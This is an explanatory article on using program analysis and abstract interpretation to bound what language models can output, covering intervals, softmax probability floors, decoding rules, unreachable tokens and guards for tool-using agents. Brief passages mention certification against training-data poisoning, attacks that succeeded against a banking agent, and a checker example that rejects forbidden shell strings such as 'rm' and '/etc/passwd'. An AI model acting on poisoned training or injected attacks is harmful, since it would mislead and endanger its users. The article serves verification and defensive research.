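# Bounding what a language model can output with program analysis

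## Background: sound over-approximation and how a language model writes

Program analysis is a branch of computer science that establishes facts about all possible runs of a program without running it. Its main users build large safety-critical systems in aviation, cars and healthcare, where, as Cousot (2000) argued, testing scales badly and a method that covers every possible case is worth having. A language model is also a program. It consists of a neural network, which is a very long arithmetic formula whose constants come from training, and a short loop that uses the network to produce text one piece at a time. The methods that prove facts about flight software might therefore also prove facts about the text a language model can produce.

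### Sets in place of runs

Consider a program of three lines, in which every variable holds a whole number:

```
x = input()            (a whole number from 0 to 10)
y = 10 - x
z = 100 / (x + y)
```

A run is one execution of the program on one choice of input, so this program has eleven runs. After the second line, they give eleven pairs of values for x and y: (0, 10), (1, 9) and so on up to (10, 0). Those pairs are the program's behaviour at that point. In every pair x + y equals 10, so the third line never divides by zero and z is always 10.

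Eleven runs are few enough to list, but a program with two 64-bit inputs has 2¹²⁸, too many for any computer. An analysis therefore stores a larger set that has a short description, and the simplest such description is one interval for each variable. The first line gives x the interval [0, 10]. In the second line, the smallest possible result is 10 − 10 and the largest is 10 − 0, so y also gets [0, 10]. These two intervals take only four numbers to store, but they allow 121 pairs, of which eleven occur and 110, such as (0, 0) and (3, 3), never do. The larger set is an over-approximation, meaning that it contains every behaviour of the program and may also contain some that never occur.

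The extra pairs cause a false alarm on the third line. Adding the two intervals gives [0, 20] for x + y, which contains zero, so the analysis has to warn of a possible division by zero. Each step of the calculation is correct, but separate intervals for x and y can't record that y falls as x rises. If the divisor is x + y + 1 instead, the same analysis gives [1, 21], which excludes zero. Even though most of the pairs the analysis covers never occur, this proves that no run divides by zero, because every pair that can occur is among them.

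An analysis is sound if the real system never violates its bounds. A sound analysis can raise false alarms but cannot miss an error of the kind it looks for. Soundness does not guarantee precision, which is how little the analysis adds to the set of values the system can actually produce. An analyser that always answered "z may be any number" would be sound but useless. A bound is called vacuous when it is so wide that it excludes nothing of interest.

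A more precise analysis usually needs a richer shape. Cousot's web page *Abstract Interpretation*, last updated in 2008, lists several, including octagons, which store constraints of the form ±x ± y ≤ c for pairs of variables. An octagon can store both x + y ≤ 10 and −x − y ≤ −10, which together imply x + y = 10 and remove the false alarm above. But the number of constraints grows with the number of pairs of variables, while for intervals it grows only with the number of variables. The family of shapes that an analysis uses is called its abstract domain. For neural networks, the usual choices beyond intervals are zonotopes and linear relaxations, which also record how quantities vary together.

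### Abstraction, joining and widening

Cousot and Cousot (1977), in *Abstract interpretation*, gave this way of working its general theory. Two functions connect the true sets with their descriptions. For a non-empty set S of whole numbers, and for an interval [a, b] whose ends may be infinite, they are:

```
abstraction:        α(S) = [min S, max S]
concretisation:     γ([a, b]) = { n : n is a whole number and a ≤ n ≤ b }
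```

Abstraction (α) turns a set into its description, and concretisation (γ) turns a description back into the set it stands for. Applying α and then γ never loses an element, so S ⊆ γ(α(S)), but it may add some. For example, the set {1, 9} becomes the interval [1, 9], which stands for all nine integers from 1 to 9.

Every operation f of the program then needs a counterpart F that works on intervals, and the counterpart has one obligation:

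```
{ f(n) : n in γ(I) } ⊆ γ(F(I))        for every interval I
```

In words, the interval that F returns must contain every value the real operation can produce from values in the input interval. In *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation*, Cousot (2024) recalls the main theorem of the early work: if each step meets this requirement, then at any point of any execution the real values lie in the set that the analysis has computed for that point. The proof is by induction on the steps of the execution. To analyse a new kind of program, one therefore need only supply a correct F for each kind of operation in it, and soundness for the whole program follows.

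Branches and loops need two more techniques. Where two branches of a program meet, the analysis joins their descriptions. If x lies in [0, 1] at the end of one branch and in [8, 9] at the end of the other, the join is [0, 9], the smallest interval that contains both. This interval also includes the six values from 2 to 7, which neither branch produces.

Loops are worse, because the analysis could repeat for as long as the program does, or forever. Cousot illustrates this with a counter that starts at i = 1 and increases by one while i < m, where m is a large constant. Before successive passes through the loop, i lies in [1, 1], then [1, 2], then [1, 3]. If a bound is still moving from one pass to the next, widening extends it to infinity, or to the largest integer the machine can hold. Here the interval becomes [1, max_int] and stops changing. The loop ends only when i < m fails, so on exit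 the analysis has i in [m, max_int], although the true value is exactly m. Cousot calls this result "sound but imprecise". In this example, further passes that take the loop test into account shrink the interval and recover i = m. Narrowing ensures that such a shrinking sequence also ends. When the Cousots discovered how much others had already published on program analysis, they found that none of it had widening, so none of it could handle intervals.

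Better engineering reduces false alarms but cannot eliminate them in general. No algorithm can decide every non-trivial question about every program, so an automatic tool must fail somewhere. According to Cousot, it may run forever on some programs, be unsound, or raise false alarms. Industrial tools do achieve few or no false alarms for particular families of programs and properties. Elsewhere, false alarms are a practical problem. *Sufficient Incorrectness Logic*, a 2023 paper on reasoning about program errors, observes that professional programmers distrust tools with a high rate of them.

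### Testing and the opposite kind of approximation

Testing errs in the other direction. Suppose someone runs the three-line program on the inputs 3 and 7 and records the pairs (3, 7) and (7, 3). This is an under-approximation, a set that contains only real behaviours and possibly not all of them. Write post(P) for the set of states that a program can reach from the starting states P, and Q for the set that an analysis reports:

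```
over-approximation:      post(P) ⊆ Q
under-approximation:     Q ⊆ post(P)
```

Bruni and Gori (2024), in their lecture slides *Program analysis*, compare over-approximation with under-approximation, following a 2020 paper in which the computer scientist Peter O'Hearn built a logic for proving that bugs exist. Any error found in an under-approximation is real, but finding none proves nothing about the runs left out. Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about testing, which he said can show the presence of bugs but is hopeless for showing their absence.

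The slides also include O'Hearn's account of what an analysis may discard, which is useful for judging any method. An analysis that proves correctness may discard information along a path through the program but must keep every path, whereas one that finds bugs may drop whole paths but must keep the information along those that remain. The second approach is attractive in industry, although it gives no assurance about the dropped paths. *Mizzle*, a 2026 paper on concurrent programs, cites the analysers Pulse and RacerD as tools designed to report no false positives, and under-approximation as the justification for that claim.

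### From tokens to probabilities

Language models work on tokens, which are word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives pseudocode for the transformer, the network design of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and lists "cious", "ing" and "pre" as typical tokens. A common word such as "is" often has its own token, and the vocabulary also includes single characters, so any word can be spelled out in tokens. Each token is labeled with a number. A special end token marks the end of a text.

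The network replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers fixed for that token during training, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. All later steps are arithmetic on real numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, a feed-forward part, and normalisation steps that rescale each vector using its own mean and spread.

Attention moves information between positions. For each position, the layer computes a query vector and takes its inner product with the key vector of that position and of each earlier one. It turns these products into weights that add up to 1, then uses them to average a set of value vectors into an update for the position. Later tokens don't affect this update, which allows the network to predict them.

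The feed-forward part processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a fixed curved function to each entry, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the original vector.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a list of logits, one raw score z for each token v in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts scores into probabilities:

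```
p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)        (the sum runs over all tokens u)
```

With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The network outputs these probabilities, and a separate decoding rule picks the next token from them. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, which is the first one in this example. Full sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so the third token comes up about once in eleven draws. The other common rule samples only from the most likely tokens. It keeps either a fixed number of them or as many as it takes to reach a fixed share of the total probability, sets the probabilities of the rest to zero, and rescales. If it keeps two tokens in the example, their probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27, and the third token cannot occur. Phuong and Hutter's pseudocode also includes a temperature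 τ and raises each probability to the power 1/τ before rescaling. This is the same as full sampling at τ = 1, and it approaches greedy decoding as τ approaches zero.

### The generation loop as a program

Producing a whole text means repeating this step, with each new token appended to the input of the next:

```
text = prompt
repeat
    logits = model(text)
    token  = choose(softmax(logits))
    text   = text + token
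until token = END or text has reached the length limit
```

This is an ordinary program with a loop, a choice that is random unless decoding is greedy, and one very large function in the third line. Running it a thousand times and reading the results is testing, which gives an under-approximation of the program's possible outputs. If one of the thousand texts contains a password, the program can print that password, but if none does, the next run still might.

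*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) identifies randomness as the difference between language models and the image classifiers and object detectors that most verification work had focused on. A language model can give different outputs for the same input. Program analysis can handle this fairly easily by treating a random choice as a branch with one arm for each possible outcome and keeping all the arms. But the analysis then tracks which tokens can occur without recording how likely they are.

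The size of the function in the third line is a more serious problem. Huang and colleagues expected methods that take the network's parameters as input to work badly in practice at the scale of language models, and advised researchers to concentrate on methods that treat the model as a closed box. Their judgement was about the amount of computation required, so it does not affect the theorem about step-by-step soundness. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, describe abstract interpretation as the most popular framework for analysing realistic deep networks efficiently, but add that the strong nonlinearity of such networks raised research problems that ordinary programs had not. Their claim covers deep networks in general, so it does not settle whether these methods work at the scale of language models.

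Intervals suit the computation inside the third line, where everything is a number, but they suit the variable `text` badly. Token numbers are arbitrary labels, so the tokens numbered 400 to 900 may have nothing meaningful in common. Listing all candidate texts is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ continuations of twenty tokens. The set of all token sequences up to the length limit is easy to describe and certain to contain every output, but it is the same for every model and prompt, and it excludes nothing. A useful analysis must compute from this program a set that is certain to contain its behaviour and still rules out some possibilities.

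## Which object a bound describes: numbers, tokens, texts or probabilities

The behaviour of the three-line program was simply a set of pairs of numbers, but an analysis of a generation loop can describe the logits from one pass through the network, the token that the decoding rule picks, the finished texts, or the probability that a text has some property. Published definitions differ on which of these is the output. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) defines a language model as a function from a string to a probability distribution over the next token. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) defines it as a function from a prompt to a distribution over finite strings. Both definitions describe the same machinery, but a bound on the first function covers one token, while a bound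 on the second covers a whole text.

### A toy model

The differences are easiest to see in a model small enough to compute by hand. Its vocabulary is a, b and end, and its next-token probabilities depend only on the last token.

| Text so far | a | b | end |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| last token is a | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| last token is b | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Take the property "contains no b". The texts that have it are the empty text, a, aa, aaa and so on. The empty text has probability 0.1 and the text a has 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Each further a multiplies the probability by 0.2, so under full sampling

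```
P(no b) = 0.1 + 0.42 × (1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + …) = 0.1 + 0.42 / 0.8 = 0.625
```

The other 0.375 is the total probability of texts with at least one b. The sum is this simple only because all texts that end in the same token have the same probabilities for what comes next, which is not true of a transformer.

### Four choices

"The model's output is bounded" has no definite meaning until someone fixes four things: the set of prompts X, the output object, the decoding rule D and the property φ. Write Obs(M, D, x) for the set of values that the output object can take when model M runs on prompt x under rule D. The general statement is then

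```
for every x in X, and for every o in Obs(M, D, x):    o has property φ
```

The first "for every" ranges over prompts, so a single bad prompt in X makes the statement false. The second ranges over the outcomes that random choices in decoding can produce. If the object is the list of logits for the next token, Obs holds one value for each prompt, because the network's arithmetic has no random step. If the object is a finished text, Obs holds every text with a probability above zero. If the object is the probability that a text contains no b, Obs again holds one value for each prompt, and φ might be "at least 0.99". When these values can't all be listed, an analysis computes an over-approximation of them and checks that everything in it has property φ.

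The set X can be as small as one prompt. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, study the probability of a harmful response to one fixed prompt. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, examine a small GPT-2 that turns the description of a machine part into a sequence of manufacturing steps. Only 7,840 different descriptions exist. They replace the first "for every" with the fraction of test inputs on which a property holds with at least a chosen probability. Other guarantees keep the prompt fixed and vary something else. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, study what a model can write after it is retrained on data in which an attacker may have changed a limited number of examples.

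The decoding rule can change the answer even when the model and the prompt stay the same. On the toy model, greedy decoding picks a and then end, so its text never contains b. Sampling from the two likeliest tokens can pick b only at the first step, where rescaling gives it a probability of one third, so the text contains no b with probability 2/3. Under full sampling, that probability is 0.625. Spieker and colleagues found such a gap in their trained model, one version of which scored 100% on the test set but assigned over 9% of its probability to sequences that greedy decoding never selects. Temperature can also change the result. In an example by Nazeri and colleagues, sampling at temperature 0.7 produced no harmful responses, whereas sampling the same prompt at 1.0 produced four.

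Choosing which object to bound also includes setting a length limit, which determines when a text counts as finished. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) compute bounds for responses of at most 16 or 32 tokens, depending on the task, sampled at temperature 1. They state that their guarantees do not cover other decoding rules.

### Logits and the likeliest next token

Suppose the toy model's logits are the natural logarithms of its probabilities, so that softmax returns the table above. Over the three rows, the logits have these ranges:

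```
a:      −1.61 to −0.51
b:      −2.30 to −1.20
end:    −2.30 to −0.36
```

An analysis that knows only the ranges must allow for b's highest score occurring together with the lowest scores of the other two:

```
p(b) ≤ exp(−1.20) / (exp(−1.20) + exp(−1.61) + exp(−2.30)) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.5
```

This bound is true but loose, because the probability of b never exceeds 0.3. A user can conclude that no single step picks b with a probability above one half. However, b may still be likely to appear somewhere in a long text, because the same chance may come up at every step.

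The ranges don't even show that a is always more likely than b, since b's highest logit is above a's lowest. Separate intervals for x and y lost the fact that x + y = 10 in the same way. A bound on the difference between the two logits does show that a is always more likely. The logit of a exceeds that of b by ln 2 ≈ 0.69 in the first two rows and by ln 5 ≈ 1.61 in the third, so greedy decoding never picks b.

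A common goal at this level is to prove that the likeliest next token is stable, meaning that the token t with the highest logit on the original prompt keeps the highest logit on every prompt in X. It is enough to show that

```
lowest possible logit of t  >  highest possible logit of c        for every other token c
```

In the toy model, the logit of a is 0.69 higher than the logit of b at the first step, so a remains the most likely first token under any change to the prompt that moves each logit by at most 0.34.

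*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies this test to GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, under small changes to the input vectors. It compares the top token directly with its closest rivals. For each remaining token, it adds the most that the logit could rise to the original logit. This maximum rise is the length of the token's output vector times the distance that the network's final internal vector can move. The paper estimates that distance by taking the largest movement in 20 random trials and doubling it for safety. With a factor of 1.5 instead of 2, two inputs passed the test even though a deliberate search then found changes that altered their top token. The comparison is valid if the distance is right, but sampling cannot guarantee that, so the result is not sound.

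Even a fully sound result of this kind covers only the greedy choice of one token. Sampling can still pick another token, and a stable token can still be wrong. Certificates for separate positions also do not automatically add up to a certificate for a text. Ghitu and Wicker point out that a certificate for the tenth token assumes that the first nine have not changed. If an attacker can change the third token, the network may compute the tenth from a different input, and the certificate no longer applies.

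Ghitu and Wicker also question whether stability is the right property. They call an answer stable if no token in it changes, and valid if it is not in a predefined set of harmful answers. Advice on cleaning a kitchen counter can start with a different word and be just as safe, as long as it does not recommend mixing bleach with ammonia. But in a laboratory protocol, a change from 2.3 g to 2.2 g may matter, so it makes sense to require stability there.

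### Sets of texts and their probabilities

For whole texts, the strongest claim is that no text the loop can produce violates the property. A proof of this would hold however many times anyone ran the model. But no entry in the toy model's table is zero, so under full sampling the smallest correct set contains every finite sequence of a's and b's. If the decoding rule keeps only the two most likely tokens, b can appear only as the first token, so no text contains b twice. The set doesn't show how often texts begin with b, because it doesn't distinguish a text of probability 0.3 from one of probability 10⁻³⁰.

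Conclusions of this kind hold only if the deployed system drops the unlikely tokens. Gross and colleagues analyse a process that follows at most k tokens at each step, starting with the most likely and stopping once their probabilities add up to a threshold α. All other tokens lead to a terminal state, where the analysis stops. On the toy model with k = 2 and α = 0.9, this process reaches b with probability 0.3, compared with 0.375 under full sampling. The difference of 0.075 comes from texts such as ab, in which b was the least likely choice. A probability of zero in the reduced process therefore does not show that the full model cannot produce the text.

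The alternative is to ask how likely the property is. Wadhwa and colleagues define this probability as a sum over finished texts:

```
μ(y) = product of the probabilities of the tokens of y, each given the prompt and the tokens before it
P(φ) = Σ μ(y)        over all finished texts y that have property φ
```

An analysis returns two numbers L and U with L ≤ P(φ) ≤ U. For the toy model, the first token alone gives 0.1 ≤ P(no b) ≤ 0.7, because the text ends immediately with probability 0.1 and begins with b with probability 0.3. Exploring more of the generation tree, the tree of all possible continuations, narrows the interval around 0.625. Wadhwa and colleagues classify prompts by comparing such intervals with a threshold, which they set to 0.9 in their experiments. A prompt is safe if L is at least the threshold, risky if U is below it, and undecided otherwise. The toy model is risky at this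 threshold, because the first token already shows that P(no b) is at most 0.7.

Some methods supply only one of the two bounds. The sound bound of Nazeri and colleagues is a lower bound on the probability of harm, which can prove a model unsafe on a prompt but never safe. The tool of Spieker and colleagues computes an under-approximation, so a violation may still be possible when the tool reports its probability as zero. Even with both bounds, a user learns roughly how often violations occur over many runs, but not whether a particular text will contain one. A violation with probability 0.001 per run has about a 63% chance of occurring at least once in a thousand independent runs.

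### The program around the model

A guarantee can also concern what happens after the model has written its text. For example, a program could print the toy model's text if it contains no b and print nothing otherwise. Its output would never contain b. The proof doesn't use the probability table, so it would hold for any other model. This filter doesn't improve the model, however, and under full sampling it withholds the model's text in 37.5% of runs.

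The same idea matters more for agents, systems in which a language model calls software tools to search records, send messages or make payments. *Soteria* (2026) treats the trace of a run as the output, meaning the list of tool calls with their arguments and results. One of its example rules requires the agent to look up a reservation before cancelling it. The rule applies to the order of the calls, whatever text the model wrote between them. *LEANGUARD* (2026) puts a guard between the model and its tools and lets a call through only if it meets the policy's conditions. In its example, the guard denies a request because the customer has not confirmed it and the card is not on the account.

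Some properties of the surrounding program can be defined only by comparing runs. For example, a banking agent might send a bland email only if the account balance is above a certain amount. Neither the email nor its absence looks suspicious, but the recipient can learn something about the balance from whether the email arrives. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, prove that programs in their small language for agents have a property called noninterference, which rules out such leaks. Roughly, two runs that differ only in secret data must have the same distribution of publicly visible results. The theorem covers every program in the language, including agents that run code written by the model, but it does not cover what an observer can learn from whether a run finishes.

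A theorem about the flow of data does not prove that every attack fails. On a banking benchmark, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs of an agent built in the language of Garby and colleagues. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) lists more general gaps: the written rules may not express what their authors meant, the formal model of the environment may be inaccurate, and a guard may block every unsafe single action without making the task as a whole safe.

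### Checkers and lasting violations

To bound the probability that a model's output has some property, an analysis needs a checker, which is a deterministic procedure that reads a finished text and returns yes or no. Wadhwa and colleagues call this an oracle and accept any such procedure, from a string search to a learned classifier or a second language model run without randomness. Their bounds apply to the checker's verdict, which may not match what people mean by "toxic" or "secure".

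For some properties the verdict is certain before the text is finished. A violation is lasting if no later token can undo it:

```
s contains a lasting violation   ⇔   every finished text that begins with s violates φ
```

Nazeri and colleagues define harm so that every longer response that begins with a harmful response is also harmful. They compare this to safety properties in formal methods, where a robot that has hit an obstacle has failed no matter where it goes next. The property "contains no b" works the same way, so the toy model's first token was enough to lower the upper bound by 0.3.

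A ban on a particular string is the simplest case, because once the string has appeared, no continuation can remove it. But if the text must end with a citation, a checker generally has to wait for the end token. An unfinished text without a citation can still gain one, and a text that ends with a citation stops meeting the requirement if the model adds another sentence.

Valid JSON, a strict format for structured data, falls between these cases. The fragment `{"name": "Ada"` is invalid as it stands, but one closing brace completes it. The fragment `{"name": ]` has no valid completion, so its violation is lasting. An ordinary JSON checker rejects both, so detecting lasting violations early requires a different test, one that checks whether any valid completion exists. *Specification-Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (2026) uses such a test at each decoding step to remove values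 that cannot lead to an output satisfying the specification. A length limit makes the test stricter, since a fragment also has no valid completion if too few tokens remain to close its open brackets.

An analysis takes less computation and gives tighter bounds if it rejects a response as soon as it contains a violation that later text cannot undo. Wadhwa and colleagues work through an invented example in which a model answers a request to list files with shell commands, and the checker rejects any response containing `rm`, `chmod` or `/etc/passwd`. If the analysis waits for finished responses, it runs the network eight times and bounds the probability of an acceptable response between 0.58 and 0.91. If it rejects a response as soon as a forbidden string appears, it runs the network five times and the upper bound falls to 0.83. If the probability of an acceptable response must be at least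 0.9, the first analysis leaves the prompt's status open, while the second classifies the prompt as risky.

The shortcut is unsound for violations that are not lasting. An analysis that rejected every unfinished text without a citation would count many acceptable texts as violations, and its upper bound could fall below the true probability. For toxicity, Wadhwa and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the property. Their checker rejects a response if a classifier scores it, or any beginning of it, at 0.5 or higher for toxicity. This makes every violation lasting, but it also rejects responses that sound toxic halfway through and harmless as a whole. For insecure code, they assume that once one of their detection rules matches, it will match every continuation. If later code could make a match disappear, their upper bounds for that task might be too low.

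## Why the set of possible texts is usually every text

Under full sampling, the toy model can write every finite sequence of a's and b's. A real language model can likewise write every sequence of its tokens, whatever it has learned. The argument has four steps:

1. Softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero.
2. Full sampling can pick any token whose probability is above zero.
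3. The probability of a text is therefore a product of positive numbers, so every text up to the length limit can occur.
4. A sound set must contain every text that can occur, so the smallest sound set contains all of them.

Softmax gives every token a positive probability because exp(z) is positive for every finite logit z. Researchers have proposed other output layers, but the standard softmax is still the most popular choice for modern transformers, according to *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026).

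The argument holds for any prompt and any training. Nazeri and colleagues observe that the size of the generation tree doesn't depend on the model's parameters. Safety training can make a harmful text much less likely, but it doesn't remove that text from the set of possible texts. A more precise abstract domain doesn't help either, because it can remove only behaviours that never occur. Here every text can occur, so the set of all texts is already exact.

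### A floor under every probability

"Above zero" could mean any positive number, but the network's last steps give an explicit minimum. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, note that virtually all widely used language models normalise the internal vector just before computing the logits. Root-mean-square normalisation, the simpler of the two common kinds, takes a vector x with d entries (d is the network's width) and rescales it:

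```
n = x / √(ε + mean of the squared entries of x)        so  ‖n‖ ≤ √d
```

Here ‖n‖ is the Euclidean length of n, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Without ε the length would be exactly √d, and with it the length is slightly less. The model then multiplies n entry by entry (⊙) by a learned gain g and takes the inner product with the output vector w_i of each token i:

```
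z_i       = w_i · (g ⊙ n)
z_i − z_j = (g ⊙ (w_i − w_j)) · n  ≤  √d · ‖g ⊙ (w_i − w_j)‖
```

The inequality holds because the inner product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths. Let D be the largest value of the right-hand side over all pairs of tokens. Anyone who has the model's weights can compute D without running the model, and no prompt can push two logits further apart than D. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(z_i) then gives a floor for a vocabulary of V tokens:

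```
p_i = 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠i} exp(z_j − z_i))  ≥  1 / (1 + (V − 1) · exp(D))
```

With V = 50,000 and an illustrative D = 20, every token has a probability of at least 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ at every step, and any text of 100 tokens has a probability of at least 3 × 10⁻¹³³⁹. A trained model may have a much larger D, and these lower bounds shrink exponentially as D grows. Sampling at temperature τ replaces D with D/τ, so at τ = 0.5 the lower bound per token falls to about 8.5 × 10⁻²³.

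The same cap also keeps every token's probability at or below 1 / (1 + (V − 1) · exp(−D)), because no logit can exceed the others by more than D. With these numbers, that limit is about 0.9999, so a text of 100 tokens has a probability of at most about 0.99, however predictable the prompt makes it.

The other common kind, layer normalisation, first subtracts the mean of the entries, and after the gain it adds a learned offset. The offset adds a fixed number to each difference between two logits, so D changes but stays finite. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* applies the cap to each entry inside the network, where the k-th output of a layer normalisation lies within |g_k| · √(d − 1) of its offset. The normalised entries add up to zero and their squares add up to d, so one entry is largest when all the others are equal, and its value is then √(d − 1). For a width of 768, this is about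 27.7. The bound holds for any set of inputs and at any depth, so an analysis can use it whenever its own intervals are wider.

The forum post *The Geometry of LLM Logits (an analytical outer bound)* derives a different set that contains the logits of every prompt. It bounds what each layer can add to the internal vector and sums these bounds. The resulting set grows with the number of layers, whereas the cap from the final normalisation depends only on the model's last two steps.

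Such bounds exclude a great deal at the level of logits. Normalisation puts the internal vectors on a sphere, and the output matrix stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid with about d dimensions inside a space with V dimensions. Because of ε, the real points lie just inside the surface, so a sound set has to be the filled ellipsoid. Finlayson and colleagues measured how far outputs from four open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 8B, lay from each model's ellipsoid. Each output was always closest to the ellipsoid of the model that had produced it, by several orders of magnitude. A bound can exclude almost every list of 50,000 logits and still exclude no text, because a text is impossible only if one of its tokens has probability zero, which would require an infinite gap between logits.

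### Rounding and random seeds

The argument so far uses exact real numbers, but computers round. The smallest positive number in the common 16-bit floating-point format is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a probability of 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ becomes zero. With 32-bit numbers, the limit is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, and a token's probability becomes zero once its logit is about 104 below the highest one.

The random choice also limits which texts are possible. Samplers usually draw from a pseudorandom generator, which computes its whole sequence of numbers from a starting value called a seed. If the seed has 64 bits and everything else stays fixed, one prompt can lead to at most 2⁶⁴ texts, or about 10¹⁹. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences of 100 tokens, so strictly speaking such a program can never output most of them.

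These exclusions are real but hard to use. Whether a given text is excluded depends on the number format, the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and the generator, not on what the text means. A proof would have to model one particular installation down to the individual bit, and a change of hardware could invalidate it.

### Keeping only the likeliest tokens

A decoding rule that drops unlikely tokens is designed to exclude texts. If it keeps k tokens at each step, a prompt leads to at most k^L texts of length L. With k = 50 and L = 100, this is about 10¹⁷⁰, so the rule removes all but one in 10³⁰⁰ of the 10⁴⁷⁰ possible sequences. Vocabularies range from about 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, according to *Uncertainty-Guided Likelihood Tree Search* (2024). The largest allows about 10⁵⁴¹ sequences of this length, but the limit stays at 10¹⁷⁰ because it depends only on k and L.

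A rule that keeps a fixed share of the probability does not guarantee that only a few tokens remain. It may keep a single token when the model is nearly certain, but if all 50,000 tokens were equally likely, a 90% share would keep 45,000 of them.

We can easily check whether a given text survives the cut by computing the model's probabilities at each position and confirming that every token is among those kept. Proving that no surviving text violates a property is much harder. The tokens kept at each step depend on everything before them, so the set of surviving texts usually has no short description, and 10¹⁷⁰ texts are too many to list.

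### Greedy decoding

Setting k = 1 in the rule gives greedy decoding. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) describes it as the extreme case of cutting off unlikely tokens and notes that it often produces repetitive text. This repetition is one reason developers usually prefer to sample.

With greedy decoding, each prompt leads to exactly one text, apart from ties and rounding differences. Running the model once finds that text, which by itself is the smallest sound set of possible outputs for that prompt. Analysis is needed only for a set of prompts that is too large to test one by one. A computer can try every input to the small manufacturing model that Spieker and colleagues studied, but not every twenty-token prompt to a general language model.

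### Tokens that greedy decoding can never pick

One kind of bound covers all prompts at once. Suppose a network has a width of two and four tokens, named after colours, with these output vectors:

```
red = (3, 0)     green = (0, 3)     blue = (−3, −3)     grey = (0.75, 0)
```

Grey's vector is a weighted average of the other three, with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The logit is an inner product, so for every internal vector, grey's logit is the same weighted average of the other three logits and can't exceed the largest of them. Greedy decoding therefore never picks grey, except perhaps in an exact tie, no matter what the prompt is or what the rest of the network computes. Under full sampling, grey can still appear, but with probability at most one half.

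Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, proved this in general for any token whose output vector lies inside the convex hull of the others, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. They then looked for such interior words in small recurrent language models, an older design. In one of these, they counted 6,155 interior words at a width of 50 and 2,064 at a width of 200. At the larger width, the 500 interior words that reached the highest probabilities on the training text had an average peak of 0.113%, compared with 99.0% for the top 500 other words. The counts come from an approximate test, because computing the hull exactly was too slow above ten dimensions, and they acknowledge that they can't say precisely how well the test performed.

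An exact test followed two years later. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, ask whether any internal vector h makes token t beat every other token i:

```
(w_i − w_t) · h + (b_i − b_t) < 0        for every i ≠ t
```

The b terms are constants that some models add to each logit. These conditions are linear in h, so linear programming either finds a suitable h or proves that none exists. Running it for every token in the vocabulary would take too long, so a faster search runs first. The search starts from h = w_t. If another token has the highest logit there, the search reflects h across the plane on which that token and t tie, and it repeats this up to 2,500 times. Linear programming is then used only for the tokens on which the search fails.

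In program analysis terms, this is an over-approximation that replaces everything below the output layer with the assumption that each entry of h lies between −100 and 100. If no h in that range gives t the highest score, then no prompt can either, as long as the network's real vectors stay within the range. Grivas and colleagues assumed this range and confirmed it for two of the models where it mattered. A final normalisation could provide a proven range instead, because it bounds h for every prompt.

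Tests of seven language models, including GPT-2 and BERT, found no token that can never score highest. Of 143 translation models, 13 had such tokens. Most of these were single characters or noise, and only two were word stems, one of them "erecti". A model that can never pick "erecti" may still write the same letters with shorter tokens, so excluding a token doesn't necessarily exclude any text.

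*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) applies the code of Grivas and colleagues to two more models and finds no excluded words. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) proves that a width of two is enough, with suitable weights, to give the most likely token almost any desired probability. This is plausible because if the output vectors of all 50,000 tokens lie on a circle, each is a corner of the hull and scores highest in its own direction. The proof doesn't establish that a given trained model has suitable weights. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) shows that even a random output matrix can produce accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens.

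A narrow output layer excludes some rankings of the tokens, but this need not exclude any text, because greedy decoding uses only the top-ranked token at each step. For example, Grivas and colleagues show that with four tokens and a width of two, only 12 of the 24 possible rankings can occur.

An h that gives a token the highest logit shows only that the output layer permits the token, since the layers below may never produce that h. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, examine which vectors those layers can produce. In many transformers, each layer normalises its input, computes an update from the result, and adds the update to the original vector. Normalisation, which also limits the logits, caps what goes into the update, so the update is bounded. A continuous function that moves every point by a bounded amount reaches every point. They conclude that GPT-style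 transformers can produce any specified output from some input vectors.

This result allows the input vectors to take any values, whereas a prompt can supply only token vectors. It also doesn't show how to find a suitable input. GPT-2's output layer may therefore permit some tokens that are never the greedy choice for any actual prompt. Proving this would require an analysis that includes the layers below the output layer.

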